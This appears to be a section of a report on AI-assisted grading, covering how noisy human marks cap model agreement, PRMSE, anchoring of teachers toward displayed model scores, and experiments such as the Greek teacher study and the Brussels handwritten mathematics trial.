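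OpRaise found a milder version of the same pattern. When the examiners had given an essay 75, every model marked it several marks lower, and when they had given it 50, every model marked it several marks higher. Deborah Talmi, the psychologist who leads the project, warns in a University of Cambridge announcement (2026) that relying on current models would produce grading that "underestimates brilliance". She may well be right, but some bunching toward the middle would appear even if a model's marks were perfect, because the examiners' marks contain errors.

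### How far teachers differ

The Linux instructors agreed more closely than almost any other markers in these studies, with a correlation of 0.95, but one failed 39% of the students and another failed 45%. Their failure rates differed because many students were near the pass mark and one instructor was slightly more generous. The assistants who graded the proofs used the same rubric but chose different levels for more than a quarter of the submissions on parts C and D.

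University essays usually have less protection against these differences. Only one academic marked each of Kay and colleagues' essays, so when the model's mark was 24 below the human one, nobody knows how much of the gap came from a harsh model and how much from a generous marker. Kay and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing models with a consensus of several people. OpRaise used moderated marks, which had been through the university's usual checks, but it still had only one official mark per essay. OpRaise says that two essay markers often agree only moderately, and that the models at Cambridge came close to that level of agreement.

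### The best a perfect model could do

Errors in the human marks limit how well any model can agree with them. Suppose T is the average score that a very large number of qualified teachers would give an essay. A single teacher's score is then H = T + e, where e is her error on that essay, which might arise because she was tired, liked the topic or missed a paragraph. Assume that two teachers are equally reliable and that their errors are unrelated to T and to each other.

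Two teachers' scores then have only T in common, and their correlation is the share of the variance in H that comes from T:

r(H₁, H₂) = Var(T) / Var(H) = 0.70

A perfect model would give every essay exactly T. Its correlation with one teacher would be:

r(T, H) = SD(T) / SD(H) = √0.70 = 0.84

In this case, a model with a correlation of 0.84 could not do any better, though a school might conclude that it needed improvement. If the two teachers correlated at only 0.50, the highest correlation the model could reach would be 0.71.

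Under these assumptions, dividing the model's correlation with one teacher by 0.84 gives its correlation with T. A model at 0.70 would correlate with T at about 0.84, the same as a single teacher. A model at 0.75 would correlate with T at about 0.90, making it a better guide to the average teacher's view than any single teacher is. A model can therefore agree with teachers more than they agree with each other without this being a sign of error.

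Human error explains very little of the gap on the Linux exam. The three instructors' grades correlate at 0.95, which means their average correlates with T at about 0.99. The best model reached 0.89, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from the model or from a consistent difference between how it and the instructors read the questions.

The formula makes more difference for essays. A perfect model would give a narrower range of marks than a teacher does, because the teacher's errors push some marks too high and others too low. If teachers' marks correlate at 0.70 with each other, the perfect model's marks would have 84% of the spread of a teacher's. OpRaise treats anything below 100% as compression, and its results run from 47% for Gemini at Cambridge to 82% for Claude at Nottingham. If examiners' marks at Nottingham correlate at about 0.70, Claude's marks there show hardly any compression.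 Gemini's 47% is much too low to be explained by teachers' errors.

The gaps at the top and bottom can arise in the same way. An essay with an unusually high mark is more likely to have had a generous marker, so its T is probably lower than that mark. If the average is 66 and teachers correlate at 0.70, the expected T for an essay marked at 80 is 66 + 0.70 × 14, or about 76. For an essay marked at 50, it is about 55. A perfect model would therefore appear to take about 4 marks off the strong essay and add about 5 to the weak one. This effect may explain part of OpRaise's "several points". The gaps of 13 and 16 marks in the bioscience essays are far bigger, so the models there did fail to separate strong work from weak.

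### When teacher and model share a mistake

All of this assumes that the teacher and the model make unrelated errors. If both give extra credit for length or fluent writing, their scores will agree more often without being more accurate.

Suppose that 60% of the variance in a teacher's scores comes from the quality of the essay, 10% from its length and 30% from her own errors, and that length is unrelated to quality. If other teachers favor long essays to the same degree, any two teachers' scores will correlate at 0.70. A model that scored quality perfectly and ignored length would correlate with a teacher at √0.60, or 0.77. A second model that rewarded length just as teachers do would correlate at √0.70, or 0.84. The second model would agree more closely with teachers, but its scores would correlate with quality at only 0.93, compared with 1 for the first. Adding more teachers would not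 reveal the problem, because the average of their scores would still include any habit they all share.

OpRaise tested for this kind of influence and found that the models gave slightly higher marks to longer essays and to those with more varied vocabulary, more complex sentences and more words linking ideas. The examiners' marks showed almost none of these effects. This difference probably lowered agreement between examiners and models slightly for these essays. Examiners in other subjects, or teachers of younger students, may be more influenced by length.

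Agreement between the models themselves is the stronger sign of shared errors. Each pair of models had a kappa above 0.74, higher than the combined models had with examiners at any of the three universities. Greater consistency than human markers is probably not enough to explain this, although Gemini and Claude repeated the same mark 98 to 99% of the time when they marked 100 essays again over five days.

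A rough calculation shows why. If two models had only T in common, a kappa of 0.74 between them would mean that each correlated with T at about 0.86. At Manchester Metropolitan, the combined models' ranking of the essays correlated with the examiners' at 0.36. On that assumption, an examiner's marks would correlate with T at only about 0.42, and two examiners' marks would correlate with each other at about 0.18, which seems too low even for essays. The calculation treats kappa as a correlation and applies a figure from all three universities to one of them, but the result is still low enough to suggest that the models share tendencies that examiners don't. Agreement among three models is therefore weaker evidence for a mark than agreement among three independent markers. OpRaise also found that averaging the models did not remove the bunching.

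Teachers and models can also make the same mistake because they work from the same materials. If the official solution contains an error, a teacher and a model that both follow it will agree in marking correct answers wrong. Yeadon and colleagues included a condition in which the models received a false solution. A model that sees a teacher's past grades as examples may also pick up her grading habits, and will then agree with her more than with her colleagues.

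### PRMSE, a measure for noisy human scores

PRMSE, or proportional reduction in mean squared error, estimates how well a model predicts T when the only scores available are imperfect human ones. Researchers at the Educational Testing Service have adapted it for automated scoring. It compares the model with the crudest possible grader, one who gives every essay the average score, and shows what share of that grader's squared error the model removes:

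PRMSE = 1 − average of (M − T)² / Var(T)

A value of 1 means the model gives T every time, and 0 means it does no better than giving everyone the average score. Nobody can observe T directly, but two separate human scores for some of the essays are enough to estimate the two quantities in the formula.

Suppose two teachers grade a set of essays out of 20, neither is harsher overall, and the average squared difference between their scores is 6. Each teacher's errors account for half of that, so they have a variance of 3. If each teacher's scores have a variance of 10, the variance of T is 10 − 3, or 7. The two sets of scores then correlate at 7/10, or 0.70, as in the earlier example.

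Now suppose the average squared difference between the model's grades and one teacher's is 5. The teacher's errors account for 3 of this, which leaves 2 for the model's. PRMSE is 1 − 2/7, or 0.71. Without the correction, the result would be 1 − 5/10, or 0.50, and the teacher's errors would be counted as the model's.

Unlike correlation, PRMSE also falls when a model's scores are consistently too high. If this model added 2 points to every essay, its average squared error would rise from 2 to 6 (assuming its scores were not already too high or too low on average), and PRMSE would fall to 0.14.

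Shared errors are still a problem because, if the model tends to be wrong in the same direction as the teacher, subtracting all of her error takes away too much. In the example, a correlation of about 0.3 between their errors would mean that the model's true squared error was 4. The correct PRMSE would then be 0.43, but the calculation would still give 0.71. An estimate above 1 suggests that the errors are correlated or that the sample is too small.

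The bioscience and psychology essays each have only one official mark, so nobody can calculate PRMSE from them. A school that wanted to use PRMSE would need a second teacher to grade some of the work without seeing the first teacher's scores or the model's. A few dozen essays would give only a rough estimate of how much the teachers differ.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

PRMSE describes a whole set of scores, so it cannot show whether the model or the teacher was wrong about a particular answer. When M and H differ, there are three main possibilities: the model made an error, the teacher made an error, or the rubric allows both scores.

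The proof course had examples of each. When the model took marks off for an unusual but valid route, it broke an instruction in its prompt, which is clearly a model error. When a teaching assistant overlooked a flaw in a proof, the error was the assistant's, and a model that lowered the score was right. When one grader called a gap minor and another called it major, both could often defend their choice from the rubric. The skipped steps are harder to classify. The course allowed them, but the model seems not to have been given that rule in writing, and better instructions might have fixed the problem without a better model. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend writing such conventions down where teaching assistants can edit them.

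The puddle answer, which described evaporation without naming it, raises the same question. If the rubric requires the word, the correct grade is 2, and a teacher who gives 3 is wrong even if her reasons are sensible. If it requires only the idea, the correct grade is 3. If the rubric reads only "identifies evaporation", teachers will disagree, and two runs of the same model might too. The teacher can fix this by rewriting that line of the rubric, but changing models would not help.

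To sort out real disagreements, a school can ask two or three experienced markers to grade the answers without seeing either score, and to say whether the rubric would also allow a different score. If they all give the teacher's score and rule out others, the model was probably wrong, and vice versa. If they split, or accept both scores, the rubric needs revising. Hiding the scores matters because markers who knew which one came from the model might excuse a colleague more readily than a machine, or the reverse.

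The markers should also regrade some answers on which the teacher and the model agreed, because mistakes they share appear only in those answers. Suppose the two disagree on 30 answers out of 100, and the markers attribute 15 of the disagreements to the model, 6 to the teacher and 9 to the rubric. They also check 20 of the 70 agreed answers and find 2 wrong, which suggests about 7 wrong in all 70. The model made about 22 errors (15 + 7) and the teacher about 13 (6 + 7). A school that treated the teacher's score as correct would have counted 30 errors for the model and none for the teacher.

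## How seeing the model's score changes the teacher's judgement

A displayed score pulls a teacher's judgement towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, after finding that even an irrelevant number shifted people's estimates in its direction.

Suppose a teacher would give an answer 8 out of 10 on her own, and the software shows her a 5. She thinks 5 is too low, but she looks again at a weak sentence she would otherwise have forgiven, and enters 6.5. A simple formula describes what happened:

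F = H + w(M − H)

The weight on the displayed score, w, is 0 if the teacher ignores it and 1 if she adopts it completely. Here her own score is 8, the displayed score is 5 and her final score is 6.5, so w is 0.5, because 8 + 0.5 × (5 − 8) = 6.5.

The log contains only the 5 and the 6.5, so an analyst would conclude that the teacher and the model were 1.5 points apart, when they were really 3 points apart. In general, if the teacher gives the model's score a weight of w, the gap between that score and her final grade is (1 − w) times the gap between that score and the grade she would have given on her own. Agreement measured after she has seen the score therefore overstates how well she and the model agree independently.

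### How much the pull raises agreement

The effect on quadratic weighted kappa can be large. Suppose M and H have the same average and spread, and the kappa between them is 0.60, below the 0.70 that many testing companies require. If w is 0.5 for every answer, each gap halves and the average squared gap falls to a quarter. The kappa between M and F is then 0.89. Even a w of 0.3 is enough to take the model past the threshold:

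| w | Final grade when H is 8 and M is 5 | Gap in the log | Kappa between M and F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 7.1 | 2.1 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 5.9 | 0.9 | 0.96 |

If a teacher gave the model's score half the weight (w = 0.5), a model whose scores were unrelated to the teacher's own would still reach a kappa of 0.67. A teacher would probably notice such a bad model and give it less weight, but the model's influence alone can produce respectable agreement.

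On a short scale, the teacher often can't move part of the way toward the model's score. If she would give the puddle answer 3 out of 3 and the model proposes 2, she has to choose one or the other. An average w of 0.5 then means that about half of the teachers in her position accept the 2 and the rest enter a 3. On a longer scale, the same average could come from every teacher moving halfway. The override rate would be 50% in the first case and 100% in the second, although the average pull is the same.

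Working out what grade a teacher would have given on her own requires knowing w, the weight she gives the model's score. If the model shows a 5 and she settles on 6.5, a w of 0.3 implies that she would have given about 7.1 on her own, while a w of 0.7 implies a 10.

Anchoring also brings teachers' grades closer together. Suppose one teacher would give an essay 14 out of 20 and another would give it 18, but both first see the model's score of 12. If w is 0.5 for each, they enter 13 and 15, and the difference between them shrinks from 4 points to 2. Their average falls from 16 to 14, which is 2 points too low if the right score is 16. A second teacher who has seen the model's score is therefore not an independent check on the first. A model retrained on final grades likewise learns partly from its own earlier proposals.

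### When moving toward the model helps

Anchoring does not always make grades worse, because teachers also make mistakes, and combining a teacher's score with the model's can cancel out some of them.

Take the earlier example of essays marked out of 20, where the teacher's average squared error was 3 and the model's was 2. If their errors are unrelated and neither is harsher overall, the average squared error of the final grade is:

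(1 − w)² × 3 + w² × 2

A teacher who sees the model's score may settle on a weighted average of that score and her own. If her mean squared error is 3 and the model's is 2, the final grade's error is 3 when she ignores the model and 2 when she accepts every score. It is lowest, at 1.2, when she gives the model's score a weight of 0.6. The best weight for the model is the teacher's squared error divided by the sum of the teacher's and the model's, so a novice who makes larger errors should give the model more weight than an expert should. The benefit is smaller if the teacher and the model tend to make the same mistakes.

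A teacher can do better still by varying w, the weight she gives the model's score, so that she stays close to the score when it is right and ignores it when it is wrong. This depends on her ability to tell right scores from wrong ones, which her average w does not measure. Two teachers may both average a w of 0.5, one because she accepts the right scores and rejects the wrong ones, and the other because she moves halfway toward every score.

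Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong. For example, a teacher might accept the model's score of 2 for the puddle answer without checking it, when she would have correctly given it a 3 on her own. If she would have given it a 2 anyway, the model's error did not cause hers. Telling these cases apart requires a record of the score she would give without seeing the model's, as well as the correct score.

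### Pathologists before and after advice

In a medical experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumor cells. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with an AI prediction on screen. In each round, they did half of the images under a ten-second countdown.

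With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers then modeled each aided estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction. The weights were 0.55 for the expert and 0.44 for the AI, so w was a little under one half. That is higher than in a 2009 finding, cited by Rosbach and colleagues, that people typically move about 30% of the way toward advice. It is lower than in a 2022 study they also cite, in which general practitioners moved about 54% of the way toward an AI's cancer risk estimates.

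However, 0.44 is probably too high an estimate of the pull. No group repeated the task without the AI, and some of this weight would have appeared even then. An expert's second unaided estimate would differ from her first, and the AI's prediction would help to forecast it because both are related to the true percentage. If her two estimates and the AI's prediction had unrelated errors of the same size, the calculation would give equal weight to her first estimate and to a prediction she had never seen. Real experts probably repeat some of their errors, which would make this effect smaller.

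The same problem affects the result on time pressure. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, which may mean hurried experts relied more on the AI. But hurried first estimates are also noisier, and that alone would shift weight from them to the AI.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted cases of automation bias. They checked whether each estimate reached 25% tumor cells, the minimum for a type of DNA test. In 67 of 560 judgements, an expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. The researchers report the 38 introduced mistakes as an automation bias rate of about 7%. Some of the switches may have been ordinary inconsistency between the two rounds.

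Dividing by all 560 judgements also makes the rate look low. An expert could make this kind of error only when her first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold and the AI's prediction was on the wrong side, so the rate among those cases must be higher than 7%.

The AI therefore brought estimates closer to the correct value on average, but switches to its side of the threshold introduced slightly more errors than they corrected. Similarly, in an exam with a pass mark, grades could become more accurate overall while more students near the pass mark end up on the wrong side of it.

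### A wrong score with two different labels

The largest experiment on teachers used deliberately wrong scores. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos recruited 1,339 working teachers in Greece for an online survey that took about seven minutes, and reported the results in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (PNAS Nexus, June 2026).

Each teacher saw one student exercise in her own subject, with five answers and a list that marked each as correct or incorrect. She also saw a score of 5 out of 10, which the researchers had chosen. They told her that it came from either a colleague or an AI grading system, picking between the two at random.

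The researchers kept the displayed score at 5 and varied the student's work. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the work deserved 8 and the displayed score was too low. In the lenient version, only one answer was correct, so the work deserved 2 and the displayed score was too high. The teacher then entered her own grade from 0 to 10. The researchers measured the distance between that grade and the fair one, which they call the grading fairness gap.

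| Version | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh: 5 shown, 8 deserved | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Lenient: 5 shown, 2 deserved | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

The adjusted difference controls for the teacher's subject, county and characteristics such as age, experience and how generously she had graded a practice exercise. When the score was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI gave grades about 0.3 points further from the fair grade than those who thought it came from a colleague.

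When the score was too lenient, the researchers found no clear difference between the labels. But the interval is wide and includes effects in either direction as large as the one found for scores that were too harsh, so the label may still affect how teachers handle lenient scores.

Both groups also left much of the error uncorrected. Even when the score was labelled as a colleague's, teachers who could see that four of the five answers were correct gave final scores that were an average of 1.4 points away from 8. This gap is several times larger than the effect of the label, but without a group that saw no score, it is unclear how much of the gap the displayed 5 caused.

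### What a 22% larger gap means

The most often quoted figure from this experiment is that the gap was 22% larger under the AI label. This is the adjusted difference of 0.300 divided by the average gap of 1.384 under the colleague label. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.200, or 14%.

Both percentages are based on the gap between the teacher's score and the fair grade, so they don't show how many more wrong scores teachers accepted. Different behavior could produce the same average gaps. If every teacher either kept the 5 or corrected it to 8, the average gap of 1.384 would mean that 46% kept the 5 under the colleague label, and 1.584 would mean that 53% kept it under the AI label. Alternatively, every teacher could have raised the score, to an average of about 6.6 under the colleague label and 6.4 under the AI label. A school that counted only overrides would see a difference of 7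 percentage points in the first case and none in the second.

The study's public registration describes a simpler design than the article does. Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, planned for 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label. The main outcome was how close the teacher's grade would be to the first grader's. The article instead measures distance from the fair grade. This change matters little in the harsh version, where the first grader gave a 5 and the fair grade was 8, because any grade in that range that is closer to 5 is further from 8 by the same amount.

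The division into harsh and lenient scores, which the public registration does not mention, matters more. Averaging the two adjusted differences gives an overall effect of the AI label on the gap of about 0.1 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. The main finding therefore depends on analyzing harsh scores separately. Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between the two versions when they analyzed all the teachers together, although the two intervals in the table overlap a good deal. It would be worth repeating the experiment with this division planned in advance.

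### Which teachers followed the harsh score

In the harsh version, the effect of the AI label was statistically clear in four groups of teachers:

- those younger than 51 (0.463 points)
- those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.442)
- those who taught humanities (0.533)
- those who rated their own technological skills highly (0.486)

The effect was smaller, and not clearly different from zero, among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. In the lenient version, no group showed a clear effect.

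These results are weaker evidence of differences between groups than they appear to be. An effect can be clear in one group and unclear in another even if the two groups don't differ, and some of the intervals overlap, including those for younger and older teachers. For this reason, Goulas and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the differences. Testing many groups also makes it more likely that some will stand out by chance.

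Monash University's publicity for the study, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, was less careful. It reports that younger, better-qualified and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The headline is also too broad, because the experiment found a difference only when the score was too low, and teachers said they had a lower opinion of the AI than of a colleague.

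### The missing comparison group

Every teacher in the Greek experiment saw a score of 5 before grading, attributed to either an AI or a colleague. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of that attribution. It cannot measure anchoring, because it doesn't show what grades teachers would have given without seeing a score.

In the lenient version, the average grade under the colleague label was about 3.9 if nobody graded below 2. If these teachers would otherwise have given 2, w is 0.64. But many teachers dislike giving a student 2 out of 10. If they would have averaged 3.5 on their own, w is only about 0.29, and most of the gap between 2 and 3.9 comes from generosity rather than from the displayed score.

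The task was also unusual because each teacher graded only one exercise, so the study did not test how teachers behave after seeing a tool make several mistakes, or on the thirtieth answer of an evening. The list of correct and incorrect answers made the fair grade easy to work out, whereas teachers grading a real essay have to find the errors themselves. The researchers acknowledge that this difference could make teachers rely on the model more or think more independently.

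*How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) is a planned follow-up experiment with about 1,500 teachers in three groups. One group would see no AI score, another would see a score, and the third would see the same score with a short explanation. Some scores would be wrong, to test whether teachers follow good advice more than bad. The registration, last updated in October 2025, contains no results. A separate trial planned by some of the same researchers, *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), adds students' names to the work.

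A school could estimate w for its own teachers with a simpler test on practice essays. It would show half of the teachers a score of 12 for an essay and the other half a score of 16. If the first group's final grades averaged 14 and the second group's averaged 16, the 4-point difference in displayed scores would have shifted the grades by 2 points, so w would be 0.5. The school wouldn't need unaided scores or a correct score for the essay, but it would need enough teachers in each group for the ordinary differences between them to average out.

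### Did teachers think the AI was more able?

After grading, each teacher in the Greek experiment rated the supposed colleague or AI system on five qualities, including ability, fairness and responsibility. From these ratings, Goulas and colleagues estimate that perceived ability explains 73% of the label's effect in the harsh version and perceived responsibility explains 47%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the explanations overlap. The researchers conclude that teachers let the AI's low score stand because they saw the AI as more competent.

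But the same article reports that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI in both versions. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, repeats this in an interview with Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. She says the most surprising finding was the contrast between what teachers said about AI and how they graded.

The two statements are hard to reconcile. The estimate for ability is the change in perceived ability due to the AI label, multiplied by the change in the gap for each extra point of perceived ability. If teachers rated the AI as less able, the first number is negative, so the product can be positive, as reported, only if the second is negative too. Teachers who thought more highly of the grader would then have corrected its harsh score more, which is the opposite of the researchers' explanation.

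Adjusting for teachers' characteristics could in theory reverse the first number, but this would be surprising because the researchers assigned the labels at random. The article does not resolve the contradiction, and it puts the detailed ability ratings in a supplement. It notes that the AI's disadvantage in perceived ability was smaller in the harsh version, and suggests that harshness may look like a sign of competence. This could help explain why harsh and lenient AI scores had different effects, but it does not explain why teachers would defer to the AI more than to a colleague they considered more able.

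Teachers also gave the ratings after entering a grade, so someone who had left a low score mostly unchanged may have rated the grader more highly to justify that decision. Goulas and colleagues call this part of the evidence suggestive. The evidence for the label's effect comes from random assignment and is much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it.

### Essay graders and radiologists

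In other experiments, seeing an AI's judgement improved people's own or made little difference. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) compared novice and expert essay graders with and without a language model's scores and explanations. With them, novices' average quadratic weighted kappa rose from about 0.53 to 0.66. Experts' average rose from 0.71 to about 0.77, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

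The novices probably gained more because they had more errors to correct, as the formula for the best weight predicts. The evidence does not support the claim that the model brought them up to expert level. Their kappa of 0.66 was still below the experts' unaided 0.71. The reported statistics are consistent with roughly ten novices and five experts in each condition, too few to rule out a remaining gap between the groups or a real gain for experts. The graders saw explanations alongside the scores, so it is unclear which helped.

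People can also trust a model too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment in which professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. The predictions did not improve their performance on average, while background information about the patient did. In the essay example, a teacher with a w of 0.2 would have an average squared error of 2.0, the same as if she had accepted every score, when she could have reduced it to 1.2.

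The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own evidence, although both came partly from the same information. A teacher makes the same mistake if she becomes more confident in her score because the model's score matches it, when fluent writing has influenced both scores.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to assign a case to either the AI or a human than to a human assisted by the AI. Radiologists' decisions differ from teachers' in many ways, and letting the model grade alone raises problems besides accuracy. But the study's finding is a good reason to test whether a teacher who sees the model's score grades better than the teacher or the model would alone.

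## Ways of arranging the review

A school can limit the pull of a displayed score by changing when the teacher sees it, or by having her review only some of the answers. Suppose an exam produces 1,000 short answers and a teacher needs 30 seconds to grade one on her own. Suppose also that her scores and the model's would differ on 200 answers, and that a second look takes another 30 seconds. Five common arrangements would then cost roughly this much:

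| Arrangement | What the teacher sees | Staff time | Unaided scores kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score shown first | Each answer together with M | 6.4 hours | None |
| Teacher grades first | Each answer alone, then M | 10 hours | 1,000 |
| Two separate scores | Each answer alone; a third marker settles the 200 conflicts | 10 hours | 1,000 |
| Routing | The 200 answers on which the model seems least sure | 1.7 hours | 200, if M is hidden |
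| Random audit | 80 answers picked at random, without M | 40 minutes | 80 |

The first figure assumes the 23% time saving from a trial in Brussels, and that saving is uncertain. Routing and auditing take little teacher time because most students receive M as their final grade without anyone checking it.

Some teachers object to returning grades without review for reasons other than accuracy. Swanson (2026), in *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, describes a tool he made for his engineering classes. It could return a grade and comment to a student before he had seen them. One student thanked him for an encouraging comment that Swanson had never read. The comment was accurate, but he removed the feature in April 2026 because students took the feedback for his own judgement. The tool now drafts every grade and comment, and he edits, overrides, rejects or returns each one.

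He and an administrator also agreed that a teacher should regrade contested work by hand. A few times the tool had taken off points because a screenshot cut off part of the page, and students came to him to get the points back. Regrading contested work is a useful safeguard against scores that are too low, but students have little reason to contest a score that is too high.

### Grading before the model's score appears

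If the teacher has to enter a score before the software reveals M, the log records H, M and F for every answer. She can still use the model to catch her mistakes. Seeing M may still influence her when she reconsiders, but the log will show how much she changed her score. To save time, the software could reveal M only when the two scores are at least two points apart.

When two separate scores are used, the teacher and the model grade independently and a third marker settles conflicts, as with e-rater on the GMAT. This saves no time on the first reading. Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025), in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, ran a model alongside the normal grading of an exam taken by 459 students at ETH Zurich in Switzerland. Sixteen teaching assistants spent five hours each on the grading, or about ten minutes per student, and the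 students received only the human scores. Agreement between the human and model scores was high on written explanations and reaction equations, and lower on calculations and graphs. A trial like this, which a school needs to run only once, can show which types of question are worth giving to the model next time.

A third marker who sees only the answers on which the first two disagree will miss any mistake they share. *Smarter Together* (Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim, 2026) provides some evidence of this from 2,000 answers to primary-school mathematics questions in Singapore. Two teachers marked each answer separately, and a senior teacher settled their differences. For the reference scores, a senior teacher checked every mark, including those on which two markers agreed. The settled marks matched the reference on 97% of one-mark questions, but on only 72% of four-mark questions. Some of this gap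 may be due to time pressure, since the teachers did the first marking as part of their regular work.

Matching totals can also hide a disagreement. The researchers describe one teacher who took off a mark for a missing unit, and another who took off a single mark for both the missing unit and poor presentation. The next student got the unit right but made the same presentation mistake, and the first teacher wrongly gave full marks. Comparing scores on each criterion would have revealed the problem one answer earlier.

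### The Brussels mathematics tests

Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, describe in detail how they showed the score first in real courses. They did this for six short tests in two undergraduate mathematics courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Each ten-minute test had two handwritten exercises, and the six tests together could add at most one point to a final grade out of 20.

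Staff scanned the papers, and software cut out each answer box and removed anything that identified the student. GPT-5.1 then received the image, the question, a worked solution and a grading key, and graded the answer five times. The highest of the five scores, called M, was the proposed grade. A human grader received a short report with the student's answer, all five scores, M, the model's reasoning and a flag for unusual disagreement among the scores. The grader then accepted M or overruled it.

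The grading keys needed more revision than any other part of the system, because the model followed them literally. One early key gave 4 points out of 10 for "factoring correctly", and the model awarded them for any factorization, even one that didn't help solve the problem. The researchers learned to split solutions into steps worth two or three points each and to list the acceptable alternatives.

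They chose the highest score to protect students from marks that were too low, but this rule helps some students more than others. If the model gives one answer five 6s and another answer 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, both average 6, but the first student's provisional score is 6 and the second's is 8. Students gain most when the model grades their work least consistently. A grader who is influenced by the displayed score will then leave some of that advantage in place.

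To measure the time saved, six experienced graders each graded two questions, with 30 answers per question, both with and without the model's output. Some started with the model and others without it. Grading with the model took 23.3% less time on average, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 40.5%. The interval is wide because the test covered only six questions. The paper's introduction gives the saving as 16%, without explaining the difference. Grading an answer without the model took about half a minute, so a 23% saving is about seven seconds per answer. The timings exclude writing grading keys, scanning papers and checking student numbers by hand.

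The raw times in the appendix raise another doubt. They come in pairs, and each published ratio is the second time divided by the first. This is correct if the second time is always the one with the model, but the labels are ambiguous, and each pair may instead be in the order in which the grader worked. In that case, the ratios for graders who started with the model are inverted. Correcting them would cut the saving to about 7%, with a range from 20% faster to 8% slower, and most of the apparent gain would come from grading the same question a second time.

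### Comparing assisted and unaided agreement

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues compare two kinds of quadratic weighted kappa. The first is between two people who graded without the model, and the second is between the model and each person who graded with its output on screen:

| Question | Two people, unaided | First grader and model, assisted | Second grader and model, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 3, Q2A | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
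| Test 3, Q2B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Test 4, Q1 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Test 4, Q2A | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Test 5, Q1 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Test 5, Q2A | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The model's score here is the median of its five gradings according to the original table's caption, but the highest according to the body text. A second set of kappas uses the other choice and differs by at most 0.08. The researchers attribute the low agreement on Test 3, Q2A to a grading step that both graders applied but that was not in the key.

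The average kappa is 0.82 between two people and 0.85 between a person and the model, and the researchers conclude that agreement with the model is comparable to agreement between people, and sometimes closer. But the two people graded independently, while the assisted graders could see the model's scores, so anchoring alone would raise the second figure. Under the simple formula for anchoring, and if the graders' and the model's scores have the same average and spread, an assisted kappa of 0.85 could come from an unaided kappa of 0.71 if w is 0.3, or as low as 0.48 if w is 0.5.

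A fairer comparison uses only scores from people who had not seen the model's output. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues report that the median gap between these scores was one point out of ten, and the median gap between a person's score and the model's was the same. On a typical answer, the model was therefore about as close to a grader as another grader was. This is better evidence for the model than the kappas in the table.

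The researchers also report a sign of anchoring. When graders could see the model's output, the median gap fell below the mean gap, while the mean stayed about the same. Small disagreements had shrunk, but a few large ones kept the mean up. About 3% of the gaps between a person and the model were larger than any gap between two people. Most of these are probably model errors that the graders caught. Any large error that a grader accepted would look like perfect agreement, so the model's rate of large errors may be higher than 3%.

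### How a routing system measures confidence

The Brussels researchers hoped to use disagreement among the five gradings to find the answers that needed a closer look. They calculated the variance of the five scores, the gap between highest and lowest, and how far any score was from the average. None of these gave a stable threshold for separating harmless variation from real errors, so graders had to review every answer.

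Repeated gradings show whether a model is consistent, but a consistent model can still be wrong. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on three sets of science answers, with each answer graded as meeting a criterion or not. Five repeated gradings were unanimous 89.5% of the time, yet roughly a quarter of the final grades were wrong. Even if every split vote produced a wrong grade, about one in six of the unanimous grades must also have been wrong.

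They also tried asking the model to state its confidence from 1 to 10, and looking at the probability it assigned to the "yes" or "no" in its verdict. Stated confidence needed only one grading and came closest to actual accuracy, but still differed from it by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with 23 for repeated gradings.

The models' stated confidence was not a good guide to which grades were wrong. One test measures how often a randomly chosen right grade has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The larger models averaged between 61% and 64% on the three datasets, compared with 50% for chance. If a school wanted no more than 5% of accepted grades to be wrong, it could accept only about 11 to 20% of grades without review, even from the best-performing runs.

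Answers that teachers have already marked can provide better information about how certain a grade is. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, grouped marked answers by meaning and checked whether teachers had given similar answers the same mark. If a new answer resembled a group with mixed marks, the system treated its grade as less certain. A statistical classifier combined this measure with the answer's length, the model's stated confidence, the probability it assigned to its verdict, and how consistently it graded the same answer when asked repeatedly.

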